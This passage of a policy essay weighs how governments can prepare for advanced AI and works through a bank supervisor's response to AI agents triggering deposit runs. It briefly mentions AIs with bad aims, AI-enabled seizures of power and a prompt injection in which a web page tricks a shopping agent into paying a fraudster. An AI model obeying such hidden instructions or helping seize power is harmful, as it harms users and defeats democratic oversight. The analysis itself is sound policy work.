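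But MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a slow institution also supports the other side. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this was possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If so, one sentence in the agency's rules delayed the vaccine by days during a pandemic. Someone asked what would stop the agency from approving a drug in a week might find that sentence quickly, but someone asked to prepare for a general acceleration probably never would.

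Krier, like Kapoor and Narayanan, doubts that research will accelerate so much, because it also needs experiments, money, computing power and real-world data. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they could be wrong, and they call for early warning systems for AI that recursively improves itself. They point out that a test for AGI wouldn't provide this warning, since AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other. Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that if a leading AI company needed far fewer people to produce much better systems, he would conclude that progress was faster than he had expected. A government could watch for this by asking the companies for staffing and performance figures every quarter.

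A second defence of broad preparation is that some dangers affect every institution at once. Suppose 40 hospitals, banks and water companies each plan to call in ten engineers from the same emergency firm if their AI systems fail. An inspector who read the plans one at a time would approve them all. But if the firm has 100 engineers and a faulty update to a widely used model breaks everybody's systems on the same day, 30 of the 40 will get no help.

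Some dangers don't belong to any sector, so no existing regulator would find them by reviewing its own duties. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever controls a superintelligent system could use it to take over a country. They also expect disputes about the rights of digital beings and about who owns resources in space.

They suggest leaving for later the problems that a well-behaved superintelligence could help with, and starting with those that will arrive before it does or have solutions that work only in advance. For instance, people are much more likely to agree to share power while nobody knows who will end up with it. This rule helps set priorities even for someone who thinks the word "AGI" is useless.

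Some proposals for general preparation also name institutions. *Radical Optionality* recommends strong regulators with flexible powers and access to the information they would need in an emergency. It predicts that this would cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on AI companies. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney separates disputes about values, which people have to settle through politics, from disputes about which future is coming, where governments can hedge by building institutions that adapt. Neither proposal depends on predicting when AGI will arrive. But both require the public to trust a regulator with powers whose use nobody can yet describe, and many legislatures will reasonably refuse to grant such powers.

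The date AGI arrives matters less than it seems to. *Preparing despite uncertainty* argues that even if AGI takes 30 years instead of three, society will still change in stages as narrower systems improve. Its author estimated that existing models could automate 50–60% of the tasks and services at their own company within a year or two. That is one person's guess, but an official who expects change in stages has to prepare for each stage, whatever the last one turns out to be.

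### Putting the plans to the test

One fair way to judge the charge is to ask who would carry out the recommendations in actual plans, what would make them act, and what legal power and money they would use. The opening pages of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper list six things people can do now. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes eight organisations or projects to set up. The table compares two recommendations from the first list and three from the second with part of Executive Order 14409, the 2026 order on testing advanced models.

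| Recommendation | Who acts | What triggers it | Legal power | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spread data centres and chip supply across democracies** (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Nobody named | Nothing, start now | None named | None given |
| **Make it easier for government to use advanced AI** (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | Government, but no department | Nothing, start now | None named | None given |
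| **Form a coalition of AI researchers** (Forethought) | Researchers, ideally led by a former one | A company or government project crosses an agreed red line | None needed, since members can refuse to work | None given |
| **Broker deals with AIs that may have bad aims** (Forethought) | A new independent organisation | Partly specified: an AI admits its aims or helps with safety | Contracts under current law, with details to be worked out | Money held in escrow, amount not given |
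| **Automate research on long-term strategy** (Forethought) | Possibly Forethought | Partly specified: AI becomes good enough at such research | None needed | Well over $100 million for running AI models |
| **Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws** (Executive Order 14409) | The US Treasury | The order itself | The order, with companies taking part voluntarily | No specific request for 2027 |

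The criticism is right about the first two rows, because it would be hard to tell in 2030 whether anyone had carried them out, or who was to blame if they hadn't. But these are one-sentence summaries at the start of a long paper, which MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote for people deciding what to work on rather than for a ministry.

Forethought's projects are more specific, probably because the document focuses on what somebody could set up. Its proposal for a coalition of researchers is the most complete. AI companies depend on technical staff who are hard to replace, and Forethought expects these staff to lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs. It therefore suggests that they promise in advance to act together, for example by refusing to work on a government project whose AI would help with a blatant seizure of power. Each member would make an individual pledge, which could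 help the group avoid violating antitrust law. The proposal still needs a founder and some money, but a reader could start working on it now.

Some people who began with a very general worry about AGI have moved towards specific tasks without giving up the worry. This is evidence against the stronger form of the objection, that thinking about AGI prevents useful work. Their general worry led them to tasks that no regulator was likely to propose, such as making enforceable promises to an AI.

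RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* is harder to score because it mostly describes questions. Its researchers ask which safeguards could constrain a superintelligent system and which "no regret" investments would be worth making even if a new danger never appeared. They report one common finding, that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it happens. This is surely right and a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't identify which tools and plans to start on.

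The test is biased towards governments, which have legal powers and budgets, over volunteers, who may need neither. It also favours well-documented plans, even when they are misdirected. An agency could have a clear trigger, full legal authority and £50 million, and spend all the money on the wrong problem. Passing the test shows only that people will be able to find out whether a plan worked.

### From "prepare for AGI" to a bank supervisor's first task

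For example, if Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, were told to prepare for AGI, its staff could start by dropping the term and instead listing the abilities that would matter to a bank. Agents may be able to log in to a customer's account and pay someone, place trades, or compare savings rates and move money to the best one. None of these requires general intelligence, and the danger comes from many ordinary agents doing the same thing at once.

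Even a task that seems harmless, such as moving savings, could contribute to a bank run. Suppose thousands of customers tell their agents to keep their money safe and earning a good rate. One Saturday night, a false report spreads online that a medium-sized bank is in trouble. Most people would miss it or plan to look into it on Monday, and deposit insurance gives most of them little reason to worry. But an agent can read the report at once and move the money in seconds, and it may see no downside.

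In a January post, Krier (2026) gave a general reason to expect problems of this kind. When people can act on their wishes very easily, he wrote, "you can no longer rely on inefficiency or bloat as indirect hedge", and the rules matter more. Banks, for example, have relied for centuries on depositors not bothering to switch.

Whether the bank survives the night depends on four numbers. Let $D$ be its deposits, $a$ the share of them that agents control, $m$ the fraction of that money the agents move, and $L$ the cash the bank can pay out before Monday. The bank runs out if

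$$a\,m\,D > L.$$

Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and can pay out £1.5 billion. If AI agents control 30% of the deposits and withdraw 80% of that share, £2.4 billion leaves and the bank is £900 million short. Silicon Valley Bank lost a similar proportion on 9 March 2023, when customers, mostly people with phones and laptops, withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits.

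The PRA can already demand information from banks, order an independent review of one, and make a bank hold more cash than the standard minimum. The gap is in the international rules, which require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a 30-day crisis. In most cases, the rules assume that only around 10% or less of an ordinary household's deposits would leave during those 30 days. In the example, 24% of all deposits leave overnight. Like the 15 days' notice for a vaccine meeting, the assumption made sense for people acting at a human pace.

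The same inequality supplies a warning sign. With 80% of the agents' money moving, the bank is in danger once agents control more than

$$a = \frac{L}{mD} = \frac{1.5}{0.8 \times 10} \approx 19\%$$

of its deposits. The supervisor might therefore decide to act when the share reaches 10%, which leaves some time to respond. It doesn't need to know whether any agent is an AGI.

Nobody knows $m$, but the supervisor could measure it fairly cheaply. Its staff could build a pretend bank, give the most popular agents pretend savings, show them the false report and count how many move the money. If most of the agents run on one or two models, almost none or almost all of them might move it, and the result could change overnight when a company updates its model. The staff would have to repeat the test after each major update.

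The PRA could start by running this test and asking 20 banks what share of their deposits software can move without a person approving each transfer. Three staff, each on £120,000 a year, could do this in six months for £180,000, which the PRA could take from the fees that banks already pay it. If the share passed 10% at any bank, the PRA would review how much cash that bank held.

Banks might not be able to tell agents from customers, because an agent that uses its customer's password looks much like the customer. A bank would have to guess from the speed of the clicks. One solution is to give agents separate logins with their own limits. A bank could then slow down the agents' transfers in an emergency and still let people withdraw money themselves. But if customers expect their bank to slow withdrawals in a crisis, they have a reason to withdraw their money before the crisis starts, and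 they could tell their agents to do so.

### Gaps between institutions

The other abilities on the list soon raise questions outside the PRA's remit. Suppose a fraudster hides instructions in a web page that trick a customer's shopping agent into paying him. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. It is less clear what should happen when the agent was tricked and the customer never saw the payment. That question is mainly for the regulators of payments and consumer protection.

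Trading is mostly the Financial Conduct Authority's responsibility. Firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all of an algorithm's orders at once, because faulty software can lose money very quickly. In 2012 it cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. But this rule doesn't obviously cover 100,000 savers whose agents trade through an app. Each saver can switch off only their own agent, and the app's owner can block only its own customers. Nobody is responsible for noticing when agents on ten different apps are all selling the same shares because they run on the same model.

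The company that trains the model may be outside all these bodies' reach. British regulators can set rules for technology companies that the financial system depends on, once the Treasury has designated them, but only for their services to financial firms. An agent that a customer rents to look after her savings is a service to her, not to a bank. If an update makes the agent more likely to react to rumours, the PRA can question every bank that loses money as a result, but it may have no power to question the company that made the update.

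Working institution by institution also tends to reveal only the problems that existing institutions were set up to handle. The PRA, for example, would not discover that nobody is responsible for disputes over mining the Moon. Forethought proposes a space governance institute partly for this reason, though it is much less confident about this project than about its others.

Existing institutions may also change too much for a map of their powers to stay useful. Cowen expects that people will have to rebuild all human institutions over a long period, and he isn't sure they will do it well, pointing to Buffalo, New York, where he finds almost every building from before 1940 beautiful and almost everything since the war ugly. He also describes a think tank that advertised for one person to do the work of a whole organisation with AI agents. Krier imagines a local councillor with 1,000 agents,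 and residents with better tools for holding the councillor to account. If those residents' agents sent a planning office 4,000 well-argued objections a week instead of 40, the office would keep its legal powers but could no longer read all the objections.

Speed is also a problem for the bank supervisor's plan. A popular new agent could take a bank from 5% to 25% of deposits between two quarterly reports, passing the 10% warning and the 19% danger point before anyone checked. Banks could report daily once the system for counting agents existed, but a rule requiring more cash would still take time because the bank would have to raise the money.

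A government could address some of these gaps with a small office that belongs to no sector. The office could keep a list of the models and suppliers that many public services share, run exercises in which they all fail together, and have the authority to assign each unowned problem to a named body within, say, 30 days. Calling this work "preparing for AGI" would do no harm, because a legislature could check whether the office was doing its job.

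Such an office would be badly placed to deal with the use of AI to seize power, a danger that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse as much as any other, because the people it would have to restrain might include its own ministers. That task belongs to courts, legislatures and anyone else who can refuse an order. In his January post, Krier lists his priorities as democracy, the rule of law, the separation of powers and other constitutional safeguards, and he urges technologists to work with constitutional scholars and economists who study how governments behave. A useful start would be to ask which orders now require the co-operation of many officials, and which of those a government could carry out with AI agents that never refuse.
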